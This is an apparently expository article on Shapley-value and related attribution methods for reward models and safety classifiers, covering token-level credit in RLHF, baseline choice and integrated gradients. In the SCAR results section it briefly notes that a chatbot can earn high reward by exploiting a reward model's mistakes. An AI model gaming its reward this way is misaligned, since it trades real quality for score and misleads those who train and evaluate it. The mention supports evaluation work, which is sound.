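The library also builds only one text for each coalition instead of averaging over several possible fillings. For text, its default is therefore a form of baseline Shapley, not the conditional Shapley that Lundberg and Lee recommended. Two people can both correctly report "SHAP values" for the same response and reward model even if they used different baselines.

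### SCAR's results

*SCAR* tested its method on three tasks. In the first, GPT-2 small, an early language model, continued IMDB film reviews, and a sentiment classifier rewarded positive continuations. In the second, the one-billion-parameter model Pythia-1B summarised Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, with a reward model that agreed with about 74% of human preferences on held-out pairs. In the third, the seven-billion-parameter model OpenLLaMA-7B answered requests from HH, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue.

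They compared their method with sparse credit, which gives the whole reward at the end, and uniform credit, which divides it equally among all tokens. The average rewards on the test sets, over five random seeds, were as follows:

| Task | Sparse | Uniform | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| TL;DR | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| HH | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

A chatbot can earn a high reward by exploiting the reward model's mistakes, so the researchers also had AI judges compare responses. The judges preferred SCAR's summaries to those from sparse training 61.2% of the time, and its HH responses 56.3% of the time. The judges also compared SCAR with attention-based credit, introduced in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024). This method divides the reward according to attention weights inside the reward model, which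 indicate how strongly its calculation draws on each token. SCAR won 60.3% of these comparisons for summaries and 54.9% for HH.

These are respectable improvements, although the reported variation between seeds is unusually small for separate runs of reinforcement learning. For HH, the standard deviations are 0.00 for sparse and uniform credit and 0.01 for SCAR.

The method also takes a lot of compute. On the summarisation task, a thousand training steps took 48 GPU hours with tokens as units and 7 with phrases. The two versions reached similar rewards, but the researchers had enough compute for only one run of each in this comparison. If coarse units work about as well as fine ones, training may not need very precise attributions. An auditor who wants to know which word triggered a score is less free to use coarse units.

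### SHAP scores after a softmax

Koo and colleagues also turned attributions into token rewards, using both SHAP and LIME. At first they set the weights by hand, dividing 80% of the reward according to the attributions and giving the rest at the end. They then used Bayesian optimisation, a method for searching through settings that take a lot of computation to test. In each of 25 trials, they trained the chatbot briefly with one set of weights, measured its average reward on held-out prompts, and used the results so far to pick the next set.

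The method was tested on the helpfulness part of HH and on UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences collected from an AI model. The win rate is how often an AI judge preferred the chatbot's responses after reinforcement learning to its responses before, corrected for length. MT-Bench is a separate test of conversation.

| Credit | HH reward | HH win rate | UltraFeedback reward | UltraFeedback win rate | MT-Bench |
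|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 5.94 | 48.7% | 4.35 | 57.6% | 7.17 |
| Attention-based | 6.24 | 51.4% | 4.42 | 61.4% | 7.28 |
| SHAP | 5.91 | 54.0% | 4.46 | 53.8% | 7.81 |
| SHAP, optimised | 5.99 | 55.8% | 4.37 | 60.8% | 7.37 |
| SHAP and LIME, optimised | 6.58 | 56.3% | 4.51 | 64.8% | 7.61 |

SHAP alone had the highest MT-Bench score in the study, but its win rate on UltraFeedback was almost four points below sparse credit's. On HH, it had a better win rate than sparse credit and about the same reward. Combining SHAP and LIME worked best overall. When Koo and colleagues added attention weights as a third source, the HH reward fell to 5.74. A successful search over the weights could have avoided this by giving attention no weight, and they acknowledge that 25 trials may have been too few.

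The rewards that the chatbot received were not Shapley values or Owen values, however. Koo and colleagues first put the attributions through a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, and then multiplied each share by the reward score r:

$$\text{credit}_i = r \cdot \frac{e^{\phi_i}}{\sum_j e^{\phi_j}}$$

Suppose a response scores 1 and its three tokens have Shapley values of −1, 0 and 2. The softmax gives them credits of 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84, so the token that lowered the score gets a small reward and the token that made no difference gets a larger one. The problem is worse when the score is negative. If the values are −2, 0 and 1, the response scores −1 and the credits become −0.04, −0.26 and −0.71, so the most helpful token gets the largest penalty.

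The Shapley axioms can't justify these token rewards, because the softmax breaks several of them. Efficiency still holds because the shares add up to 1, and symmetry holds if the original attributions had it. But the dummy axiom fails, as the example shows, and additivity fails because a softmax isn't linear. Strong monotonicity also fails, since a token's credit now depends on the other tokens' attributions even when its own marginal contributions stay the same.

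The softmax can also erase most of the information in the attributions. If every token in a 100-token response has a value between −0.1 and 0.1, the largest share is at most about 1.2 times the smallest, which is close to dividing the reward equally. Koo and colleagues did not include an equal split among their baselines, so it's hard to say how much of the effect in their experiments came from the SHAP values and how much from spreading the reward across tokens.

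### Why every division has the same best policy

Both papers prove that their token rewards leave the best policy unchanged, where a policy is the chatbot's rule for choosing its next token. This is reassuring for training, because a bad attribution can't change which policy is best, but the same reasoning applies to almost any division of the reward.

Let c₁, …, c_T be the credits for the T tokens of a response y to a prompt x, and suppose that they add up to the reward score r(x, y). RLHF usually includes a penalty, K(y), for drifting too far from the original chatbot, with a weight β. Training tries to find the policy π with the highest expected total:

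$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t - \beta K(y)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y) - \beta K(y)\big]$$

The right-hand side no longer contains the credits. Every policy therefore has the same expected total as it would with a single reward at the end, so the same policy is best. The argument requires only that later rewards count as much as earlier ones, which is standard in RLHF, and that the credits add up to the right total for every response.

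For "I like apples", the Shapley credits are 0.317, 0.617 and 1.167. Uniform credit would give each token 0.7, and a deliberately absurd division could give "I" 5, "like" −4 and "apples" 1.1. All three divisions add up to 2.1, so all three satisfy the efficiency axiom. The proof of policy invariance in *SCAR* uses no other axiom, so it applies equally to all three and policy invariance can't identify the right attribution.

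Koo and colleagues instead use a 1999 theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell on "potential-based" rewards. The theorem allows extra rewards equal to the change in some quantity, called a potential, from one state to the next. For a chatbot, the state is the text so far, and Koo and colleagues use the running sum of the attributions as their potential. The theorem requires the potential to depend only on the state, but the attribution for "I" depends on whether "like apples" or something else follows, so the running sum doesn't qualify. Their conclusion still holds for their actual token rewards, because those rewards also add up to the original score.

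### What uniform credit adds

If the best policy is the same for every division of the reward, the division can affect only how training reaches that policy. If all the *SCAR* runs had reached it, their average rewards would have been about equal. For summaries, the averages were 1.60, 1.68 and 4.35, so at least some of the runs fell well short. The differences measure how well the training worked in the available time.

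Sparse credit slows learning because a token's apparent success depends on everything else in the response. Rewards during the response can reduce this noise. SCAR's advantage may come from giving the chatbot rewards earlier, wherever they fall, or from putting them in useful places. The comparison with uniform credit helps separate these two explanations.

On IMDB, uniform credit accounts for 0.87 of the 2.41-point improvement over sparse credit, or a little over a third. On TL;DR, it accounts for only 0.08 of 2.75 points, and on HH it makes the result worse. Early rewards alone therefore can't explain SCAR's results, so its values must contain some information that helps the chatbot learn. This is the best evidence in either paper that the attributions reflect something real about the reward model.

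The SCAR comparison doesn't show that the useful information is specific to Shapley values, because attention-based credit is the only other informed method it tests. Removing one phrase at a time and rescaling the results might have worked equally well, as might replacing removed text with an ellipsis instead of spaces. A useful further test would be to randomly shuffle each response's Shapley values among its units, which would keep the same reward sizes but put them in the wrong places. The AI judges could also compare SCAR with uniform credit, since the researchers reported judge results only against sparse and attention-based credit.

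### Swapping one token at a time

*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, from the computer vision conference CVPR 2026, measures each token's influence without using coalitions. It uses a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution separately. A token's influence is the change in the step's score when a "null" token replaces it and everything else stays the same. As with removing one token at a time, the influences generally don't add up to the correct total, and the method misses any effect that appears only when several tokens are absent.

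Even this would require a separate call to the reward model for each token, so the researchers estimate all the influences at once. The reward model represents token i as a list of numbers, its embedding eᵢ, and the null token as another, e₀. If R is the step's score, then

$$I_i \approx \nabla_{e_i} R \cdot (e_i - e_0)$$

The gradient, ∇R, measures how quickly the score changes with small changes in the embedding. The estimate is good if the score changes roughly linearly from the real token to the null one, which isn't guaranteed in a neural network.

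Each token then gets the full score of its step plus a bonus proportional to the absolute size of its influence. In a good step, a token that lowered the score can therefore get a larger bonus than one that barely affected it. Since every token gets the full step score, the total grows with the number of tokens, and the policy-invariance argument does not apply. A version that kept the signs did worse, averaging 52.6% accuracy on seven maths benchmarks compared with 53.8%. The researchers suggest this might be due to an imbalance between the positive and negative terms.

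They also tried different null tokens while keeping the rest of the method fixed. The chatbot was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the average accuracies were:

| Reward during training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | 48.0% |
| Plus step scores, equal for all tokens in a step | 50.6% |
| Plus token bonuses, null = padding token | 53.8% |
| Plus token bonuses, null = average of all embeddings | 52.5% |
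| Plus token bonuses, null = all zeros | 51.4% |
| Plus token bonuses, null = end-of-turn marker | 50.3% |

The bonuses improve the result by 3.2 percentage points over equal credit when the padding token is the null token, but make it slightly worse when the end-of-turn marker is used instead. The 3.5-point gap between the best and worst null tokens is almost as large as the 3.8-point gap between the best and worst of the three process reward models tested. The researchers think the end-of-turn marker does badly because it suggests a completed response, which the reward model is supposed to judge. The average embedding and the zeros are artificial inputs that did not appear in the reward model's training.

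The experiment shows that the choice of baseline has practical consequences even when the reward model and the formula stay the same. But it doesn't test Shapley values, and its results are for one chatbot. A padding token that leads to good training might also give misleading explanations.

Other researchers have treated the choice of baseline as a minor detail. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) use a similar gradient estimate in *Grad2Reward* to find which tokens led a language model judge to its verdict. They note that the baseline can be chosen and pick the zero embedding "for simplicity". They then apply a softmax, which is less likely to reverse the credit than in Koo and colleagues' work because they attribute the verdict rather than the reward. If the judge finds a fault, the tokens most responsible for that finding get the largest penalty.

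Zhang and colleagues also tried using only the size of the gradient, and report that this beat ordinary training with a single reward. But the row for ordinary training in that comparison repeats the untrained chatbot's scores. Compared with the ordinary training scores in their main results, the size-only versions do worse on two of the four benchmarks. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, they score 38.7 and 38.0, against 39.5 for ordinary training and 44.5 for the full method. Some ways of calculating token-level credit can therefore give worse results than a single reward.

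### SHAP on a safety classifier

Shapley values are usually applied to safety classifiers to explain their outputs. Islam and Surdeanu used SHAP as a baseline to compare with their own classifier, which marks unsafe words itself. They trained ordinary prompt classifiers based on DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, with 86 million and 304 million parameters. For these classifiers, SHAP masked groups of tokens and recorded the change in the probability of "unsafe".

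DeBERTa's tokens are often pieces of words, so Islam and Surdeanu added up the attributions of the pieces to get a number for each word. This sum generally differs from the Shapley value that the word would get as a single unit. If "I like" were one word in the earlier example, its value would be 0.9, whereas the values of "I" and "like" add up to 0.933. Owen values avoid this problem as long as the pieces of each word form a group. With "I" and "like" grouped, the two Owen values are 0.30 and 0.60, which add up to 0.9.

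The last step labelled words unsafe if their attributions were above a threshold and safe otherwise. The threshold was the one that best reproduced existing word labels on separate data. The efficiency axiom no longer has a role after this step, since nobody adds up the attributions, and a word that made the prompt look safer gets the same label as one that had no effect.

Islam and Surdeanu used probabilities, but a text classifier example in SHAP's documentation, *Using custom functions and tokenizers*, first converts the probabilities to logits, which changes the cooperative game. Islam and Surdeanu mention a "baseline input" but don't specify what text replaced masked tokens. LIME, the other method they compared against, removes words instead of masking them, so a difference between the SHAP and LIME results could come from the formula or from the replacement text.

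Classifiers built from chatbots, such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, receive instructions and a safety policy along with the user's prompt. If someone passes the whole input to the SHAP library, it also treats the words of the policy as units and assigns them a share of the score. Explaining the prompt alone requires a function that masks only the user's words and then inserts the result into the unchanged template.

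## The case that every baseline asks a different question

Sundararajan and Najmi, and Merrick and Taly in *The Explanation Game* (2019), argue that the replacement for absent units is part of the question being asked. On this view, we can explain a score of 4 only by comparing the response with some other text that scored less, and the attributions mean little until we know what that text was. Still, people who compute Shapley values for a model often treat the replacement as a technical setting.

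Both papers begin with the puzzle that several methods are justified by the same uniqueness theorem but give different numbers for the same model and input. Sundararajan and Najmi wrote in a preprint that this makes the uniqueness result "meaningless", though their conference abstract uses the milder word "inapplicable". Merrick and Taly trace the differences to the games that the methods build. They recommend that whoever wants the explanation choose the comparison deliberately, and they cite psychology research suggesting that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one. If grading software gives an essay a B+, for example, the student probably wants to know why it didn't get an A−, so the essays that got an A− are a better comparison than all the essays in the class.

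### Baseline Shapley

Sundararajan and Najmi's preferred method is baseline Shapley. It needs the input x, the model f and a second input x′, the baseline. The score of a coalition is

$$v(S) = f(x_S;\, x'_{N\setminus S})$$

Units in S keep their wording from x, and all others take theirs from x′. The Shapley formula then applies as usual. Since v(∅) is the baseline's score, the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′).

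A unit with the same wording in both texts can't change the score of any coalition, so its Shapley value is zero. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest using this to limit an explanation to things a person could change. Someone who has been refused a loan can finish high school but can't become younger, so the baseline would have the applicant's own age.

A feature whose value equals its baseline gets no credit, even if it caused the prediction. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a medical model that predicts a patient is at high risk. The patient's blood sugar level is zero, which would be fatal, but if the baseline sets every feature to zero, blood sugar gets no credit for the prediction.

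### Three baselines for "Yes, definitely"

An invented example shows how much can depend on the baseline. A reward model gives the response "Yes, definitely" a score of 4. The response has two units, the verdict ("Yes") and the tone ("definitely"). The model's scores for this and six other texts are:

| Verdict | Tone | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | definitely | 4 |
| Yes | maybe | 3 |
| No | definitely | −2 |
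| No | maybe | 0 |
| Yes | blank | 3.5 |
| blank | definitely | 0.5 |
| blank | blank | 0 |

Each baseline picks out four of these scores and makes a game from them:

| Baseline | Neither unit kept | Verdict kept | Tone kept | Both kept | Value of verdict | Value of tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| "No, maybe" | 0 | 3 | −2 | 4 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| "Yes, maybe" | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

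With the blank baseline, "Yes" adds 3.5 and "definitely" adds 0.5, whether or not the other word is already there. These values measure what each unit adds to an empty response.

If the baseline is "No, maybe", the question is why the response scores higher than a hesitant no. Changing the verdict to "Yes" adds 3 points when the tone is "maybe" and 6 when it is "definitely", for an average of 4.5. Changing the tone to "definitely" subtracts 2 points when the verdict is "No" and adds 1 when it is "Yes", for an average of −0.5.

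With "Yes, maybe" as the baseline, the question is why the response scores higher than a hesitant yes. Both have the same verdict, so the verdict gets 0 and the tone gets the whole difference of 1.

The tone therefore gets 0.5, −0.5 or 1, and all three values are correct. The negative value arises because the reward model gives a confident no a very low score, and that text is one of the steps between "No, maybe" and "Yes, definitely". It doesn't mean that a more hesitant tone would raise this response's score, since "Yes, maybe" scores a point less.

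The blank response and "No, maybe" both score 0, so both games divide a total of 4, and a rule such as "choose a baseline that scores zero" wouldn't distinguish between them. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) recommends a baseline that has a score near zero and also conveys "a complete absence of signal", which would favour the blank. Merrick and Taly allow any input as the baseline, neutral or not, provided that people read the attributions relative to it.

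### Averaging over baselines

If no single baseline stands out, one can use several. Random baseline Shapley draws the baseline from a distribution D and gives each coalition its average score:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\big[f(x_S;\, x'_{N\setminus S})\big]$$

Merrick and Taly proved that the Shapley values of this game are the averages of the Shapley values for the separate baselines. This follows because the Shapley value of an average of games is the average of their Shapley values. If "No, maybe" and "Yes, maybe" are equally likely, the verdict gets (4.5 + 0)/2 = 2.25 and the tone gets (−0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.25. If we average the scores first, the four coalitions score 1.5, 3, 1 and 4, and the Shapley values are again 2.25 and 0.25.

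These numbers explain why "Yes, definitely" beats the average of the two rivals by 2.5 points. Tone affects the score relative to each rival, but in opposite directions, so someone who saw only the averages might conclude that tone hardly matters.

Merrick and Taly found the same problem in a model that predicts hourly bike rentals. For one prediction of 210 rentals, the hour of the day had an average attribution of 3, compared with 47 for temperature. Yet in over 60% of the individual comparisons, the hour had the largest attribution of any feature, positive or negative. They recommend checking the spread of the attributions before relying on their average, or grouping baselines that give similar attributions and averaging within each group. With 100 randomly chosen baselines, their 95% confidence interval for the hour's average attribution ran from −36 to 15, so even the sign was uncertain.

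The choice of distribution can matter as much as the choice of a single baseline. One of Merrick and Taly's toy models recommends hiring someone as a mover only if the applicant is male and a good lifter. The applicant in question is both, so the model returns 1. There are four possible baselines, and the last three columns show how often each method uses them:

| Baseline applicant | Value of "male" | Value of "good lifter" | Real applicants | Features drawn separately | Uniform |
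|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10% | 5% | 25% |
| Good lifter only | 1 | 0 | 0% | 5% | 25% |
| Male only | 0 | 1 | 40% | 45% | 25% |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 50% | 45% | 25% |
| **Average for "male"** | | | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.375 |
| **Average for "good lifter"** | | | 0.45 | 0.475 | 0.375 |

The model treats the two features identically, but being male gets much less credit when the baselines are real applicants, because 90% of them are male. An auditor looking for sex discrimination could easily be misled. The uniform distribution avoids this here, but it introduces irrelevant comparisons. In a model of income, Merrick and Taly explained a low prediction for someone with no capital gains. Over 90% of the people in the data had none either, and with real people as baselines, capital gains got an attribution of −0.03. Uniform sampling gave nearly every baseline some capital gains,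 and the attribution became −0.79.

Averaging over baselines therefore replaces the choice of a baseline with the choice of a distribution, as *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* also points out. Sometimes the question suggests which distribution to use. To explain a rejected loan application, Merrick and Taly compared it first with all applications and then with only the accepted ones. Credit score, income and debt had attributions of about zero in the first comparison and 0.02 to 0.03 in the second. The total to explain in the second was the difference between the application's risk score of 0.28 and an average of 0.05.

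### The uniqueness theorem for baseline Shapley

Sundararajan and Najmi also gave baseline Shapley a uniqueness theorem of its own. Efficiency, linearity (a slightly stronger form of additivity), dummy and symmetry are not enough when features are continuous numbers, because infinitely many methods satisfy all four. So they added two more axioms:

- Affine scale invariance: changing a feature's unit or zero point, and adjusting the model to match, leaves the attributions the same. It shouldn't matter whether a model takes temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit.
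- Demand monotonicity: if the model's output never falls as a feature increases, then increasing that feature in the input never lowers its attribution.

The proof borrows a theorem from economics about dividing the cost of a shared service among its users. In that setting the baseline is zero demand, and more demand never lowers the cost. Sundararajan and Najmi first use affine scale invariance to move the baseline to zero and make every feature non-negative. They then write the model as the difference between two functions that never decrease. For instance, x₁ − 2x₂ equals 3x₁ minus (2x₁ + 2x₂). Each function is a cost-sharing problem, for which the economists' theorem gives the answer, and linearity lets one subtract the results. (The final statement omits efficiency from the list of axioms. It has to be there, since doubling every attribution would satisfy the others.)

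Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, object to borrowing theorems in this way. Cost-sharing theorems assume that no share is negative, but attributions can be negative, so methods that this assumption rules out remain possible for machine learning models. They work this out in detail for integrated gradients, a related method, and say that the problem also invalidates uniqueness claims by Sundararajan and Najmi. To fix it, they add an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no attribution be negative if the output never falls on the way from the baseline to the input. Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen (2026), in *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)*, proved that baseline Shapley satisfies this axiom, so the same fix probably works there.

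The dispute matters less for text than it might seem, because words like "Yes" and "No" have no units of measurement and nothing in between. If we fix the baseline and let the attributions depend only on the scores of texts that mix it with the response, those scores form a finite table. Shapley's original theorem then applies, but neither theorem helps us choose the baseline.

### Integrated gradients

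Baseline Shapley changes units from the baseline to the input one at a time. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced, changes all of them together in tiny steps along a straight line, and credits each feature with its part of the change in output:

$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The two methods can disagree even with the same baseline. Let the model return the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), with an input of (5, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0). Along the straight line, x₂ is always the smaller number, so integrated gradients gives it the full 1 point and gives x₁ nothing. For the same example, Sundararajan and Najmi report baseline Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5, but these are wrong. They come from a game that drops absent numbers instead of setting them to zero:

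| Numbers kept | Others set to 0 | Others dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 0 | 5 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley values** | **0.5 and 0.5** | **2.5 and −1.5** |

By their own definition, the baseline Shapley values are 0.5 each. Non-decreasing positivity also rules out the −1.5, because raising either number never lowers the minimum. The slip supports their main argument, since the model and the input are the same in both columns and only the treatment of absence differs. In the 2017 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues gave the correct result for a similar input, where Shapley's method assigns half to each number and integrated gradients assigns everything to the smaller one. They called it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one method over the other.

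Integrated gradients also has a uniqueness theorem, with proportionality in place of demand monotonicity. Proportionality requires attributions to be proportional to the feature values when the output depends only on their sum and the baseline is zero. For (x₁ + x₂)³ with an input of (5, 1), integrated gradients gives 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1, while baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46. But integrated gradients violates demand monotonicity. In the minimum example with x₂ = 3, raising x₁ from 1 to 5 lowers its attribution from 1 to 0, although the output rises from 1 to 3. Lundstrom and colleagues' criticism also applies to the original version of this theorem, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) has since proved uniqueness from sets of axioms that include non-decreasing positivity and proportionality.

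So even a declared baseline doesn't make the attribution unique unless one also chooses between these axioms. Schut and colleagues show that both methods satisfy the same eight axioms, and that a single setting, the number of features changed at each step, turns one into the other. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, proved that the two agree both when a model only adds up separate effects of its features and when it multiplies the features together. In their simulations with small neural networks, the differences were modest.

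For text, baseline Shapley has a practical advantage over integrated gradients. No word lies halfway between "No" and "Yes", so integrated gradients interpolates between their embeddings instead. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an all-zero embedding as the baseline for text, though they acknowledge that it isn't a valid input. *Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026) uses baseline Shapley for financial text because it works with whole words and phrases, whereas embeddings may not preserve the relationships between words that the attributions are meant to respect.

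### A rival response as the baseline

For a reward model, the most natural baseline is arguably another response to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model as a proxy trained from comparisons, "not an absolute measurement device". A labeler may not know whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but can still say which of two responses is better. If A is the response and B is its rival, the attributions add up to

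$$\sum_i \phi_i = r(x,A) - r(x,B)$$

When response B is the baseline for response A, the attributions add up to the difference between their scores. The Bradley-Terry formula uses the same difference, so the attributions explain how strongly the reward model prefers A to B. "Yes, definitely" scores 1 point higher than "Yes, maybe", which gives a predicted 73% chance that people would choose it, and the whole difference is due to tone. It scores 4 points higher than "No, maybe", and the predicted chance is 98%. A blank response is harder to justify as a baseline, because labelers are rarely asked to choose between a response and nothing.

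Other work on explaining reward models also compares a response with a rival. Jiang and colleagues explain the preference between two responses instead of a single score. A rubric by He and colleagues is used to judge explanations of why a target response scored differently from a "foil". An explanation loses marks if it names a property that the foil has too. Baseline Shapley likewise gives the verdict a value of zero when the baseline is "Yes, maybe", which has the same verdict.

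Many rivals are still possible. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, the rejected responses in training data may come from the same chatbot, an earlier version, a deliberately adversarial generator or human writers, and their source affects which distinctions the reward model can learn. To explain a preference in the data, an auditor could use the response that the labeler rejected. For training, other responses from the current chatbot seem more relevant. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) takes a similar approach to reinforcement learning in general. Its baseline is a policy that replaces the real actions with default ones at the time steps under intervention.

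Using a rival response B as the baseline for response A makes the sum of the Shapley values meaningful, but not the scores of the mixtures in between. A short mixture such as "No, definitely" is still a normal response. But if A and B are long answers that reach opposite conclusions, many coalitions will mix sentences from both and contradict themselves, and the reward model may never have learned to score such texts.

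The argument from pairs doesn't apply directly to safety classifiers, which usually learn from single texts, but a similar text can still be a useful baseline. Suppose a classifier blocks "How to kill someone?" and an auditor compares it with "How to kill a computer process?" The word "kill" appears in both prompts and gets zero credit, so the object of the verb gets all of it. This would explain why the classifier treats the prompts differently, but it wouldn't show whether "kill" raises both scores. To test that, the auditor would need a baseline with a different verb.

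### Matching the units

"Yes, definitely" and "No, maybe" each have a verdict followed by a tone, so it is obvious which word replaces which. Words are harder to match in most pairs of responses, and differences in length are only part of the reason. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that the chosen responses in its data were slightly longer on average than the rejected ones, but most pairs were close in length. Two responses of equal length can still make different points in a different order.

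Matching tokens by position doesn't work well. *TokenRatio* (2026), a paper on learning token-level preferences, notes that two responses have different preceding text at the same step. If the rival to "Yes, definitely" were "I doubt it", matching by position would replace "Yes" with "I".

Chen and Guo match phrases by their role in the sentence. They explain why FinBERT, a language model for financial text, gives a sentiment score of 0.94 to a sentence saying that a company reported strong earnings for the quarter. Their baseline is a neutral sentence about a financial statement, which scores −0.04. "Earnings" replaces "financial statement", one time phrase replaces another, and "strong" replaces an empty string because the neutral sentence has no equivalent. The attributions are 0.95 for "strong", 0.05 for "earnings" and −0.02 for the time phrase. This result is sensible, but Chen and Guo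 wrote the baseline to fit the sentence. To compare two existing responses this way, someone would have to find the matching phrases.

The rival can also contain something the response lacks. Suppose the rival is "No, maybe, but ask a doctor". The advice has no counterpart in "Yes, definitely", so it needs its own unit, empty in the response and filled in the baseline. That unit's attribution measures the effect of leaving the advice out. An auditor might want to know that a response lost points for an omission, but the response has no word to highlight. Anyone who computes the attributions also has to decide where the advice goes in the mixed texts.

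Larger units are easier to match but reveal less. If the whole response is one unit, there is no matching problem, and its attribution is the difference between the two scores.

Another option is to write a rival that matches by design, like the close rewrites that Jiang and colleagues use. In their example, a user asks how to pass a chemistry exam. The preferred response advises the user to revise bonding types and practise with a friend, and the rejected one suggests maybe reading a book. Changing "practise with a friend" to "copy from a friend" makes the reward model score the preferred response below the rejected one, while replacing "bonding types" with "some things" lowers its score but leaves it above the rejected one. When a rewrite changes only one phrase, that phrase gets the whole difference in score, so the Shapley formula has nothing to divide. But the result explains the response's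 advantage over the rewrite, not over the response that people rejected.

### Choosing a convenient baseline

If every baseline is legitimate, people can pick the one that gives the answer they want. A critic of the reward model in the toy example could say that a confident tone raised the score by 1 point, its developer could say that the tone lowered the score by 0.5, and both calculations would be correct. A developer could also hide a penalty for hedging by comparing each hedged response with another hedged response, because the hedge would then always get an attribution of zero.

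Benchmarks don't easily settle which baseline is best. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) compared several treatments of absent features using the same data, models and computing budgets. A baseline of zeros did best on a test that removes the features with the highest attributions and measures how quickly the model's score falls. A version that samples realistic values did best on the reverse test, which adds features back, and produced the sparsest explanations, but it was unstable under small changes to the input. Someone who chose the test after seeing the results could defend either one. Researchers also change baselines between tasks, perhaps for good reasons. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) uses a mask token as the baseline in one set of experiments and a space in another.

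The natural reply is that people should fix the baseline and report it before they see any attributions, much as medical researchers register a trial's main outcome in advance. They should at least state what the attributions add up to. *DeltaTrace* (2026) is a good example, although it explains a language model's probabilities rather than reward scores. It defines its task as dividing the difference between two scores for the same response, one with the original prompt and one with a reference prompt that masks the tokens under study.

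For an audit of many responses, it would be better to announce a rule for choosing baselines than to choose each one separately. The rule might be to use the rejected response from each pair, or ten new responses from the current chatbot, together with a fixed procedure for matching units. This makes it harder to search for a flattering comparison. Publishing the attributions for each baseline as well as their average would also make it harder to hide effects that cancel out when averaged.

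A developer can still register a rule that they already expect to be flattering. Merrick and Taly's advice to let the person receiving the explanation choose the comparison is a better safeguard, because an auditor who suspects that the reward model penalizes hedging can ask for a baseline without the hedge. But the auditor needs access to the model and has to know what to ask. Sundararajan and Najmi concede that choosing a baseline and interpreting the results takes extra mental effort, and that sometimes no baseline is clearly better than the others.

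## The case for filling gaps with plausible text, and the case against it

Blanks, mask tokens and mixtures of two responses often produce texts that hardly anyone would write. Conditional Shapley is meant to avoid this by treating an absent unit as unknown, so a coalition's score is the average score of plausible texts that contain the kept units. Lundberg and Lee recommended this version in 2017, but it can give credit to words that don't affect the reward model's score. Whether that is a fault depends on how the attributions will be used.

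### Absent means unknown

The value function is the expected output of the model f, given the units that are kept:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, argue that v(S) should approximate f(x), the model's output for the input x being explained, using only the features in S. The conditional expectation does this best in the sense that no other prediction from those features has a smaller average squared error. Lundberg and Lee's software simplified this by filling in absent features from random rows of the data, as if they were independent of the features that were kept. Aas and colleagues warn that this can give completely wrong answers when features are highly dependent.

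Words in a sentence depend heavily on each other. Suppose we keep "I" and "apples", and a language model fills the gap with "like" 60% of the time, "eat" 30% and "hate" 10%. If the reward model gives the three sentences 2.1, 1.9 and 0.4, the coalition scores 1.87. With a mask token, it scored 1.3. Removing "like" from the full sentence now lowers the score by only 0.23 instead of 0.8, because the other two words already make "like" probable. Conditional Shapley measures how much knowing each unit changes the expected score, and knowing a predictable word changes it little.

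Aas and colleagues estimate the missing values in four ways. They fit a normal distribution to the data, fit one after transforming each feature, weight real rows by how closely they match the known features, or combine these methods. *shapr* (2025) describes software that computes conditional Shapley values for tabular data.

Looking up matching rows fails for text because long responses are almost always unique. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if no other row shares any value with the input, all features get equal attributions regardless of the model. Knowing any one feature identifies the row, so the first feature in each order gets the whole difference in output and the rest get nothing, which averages out to equal shares. A response whose phrases appear nowhere else in the dataset would therefore have its score divided equally among them. Avoiding this requires plausible alternatives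 that aren't in the dataset, and a language model is the obvious choice for generating them.

### Sampling the missing text

The empty spaces in *SCAR* stand in for what its researchers consider ideal, which is to keep the units in S fixed and sample the others from the chatbot's current policy. That would give

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim q(\cdot \mid x,\, y_S)}\big[r(x,y')\big] \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r(x, y'_k)$$

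where q is the language model that fills the gaps. For each coalition, it writes K complete responses that contain the kept units, and the reward model scores all of them. When every unit is absent, q writes whole responses to the prompt. The attributions therefore add up to the gap between this response's score and the average score of q's responses, which is easier to interpret than the gap between a response and a row of spaces.

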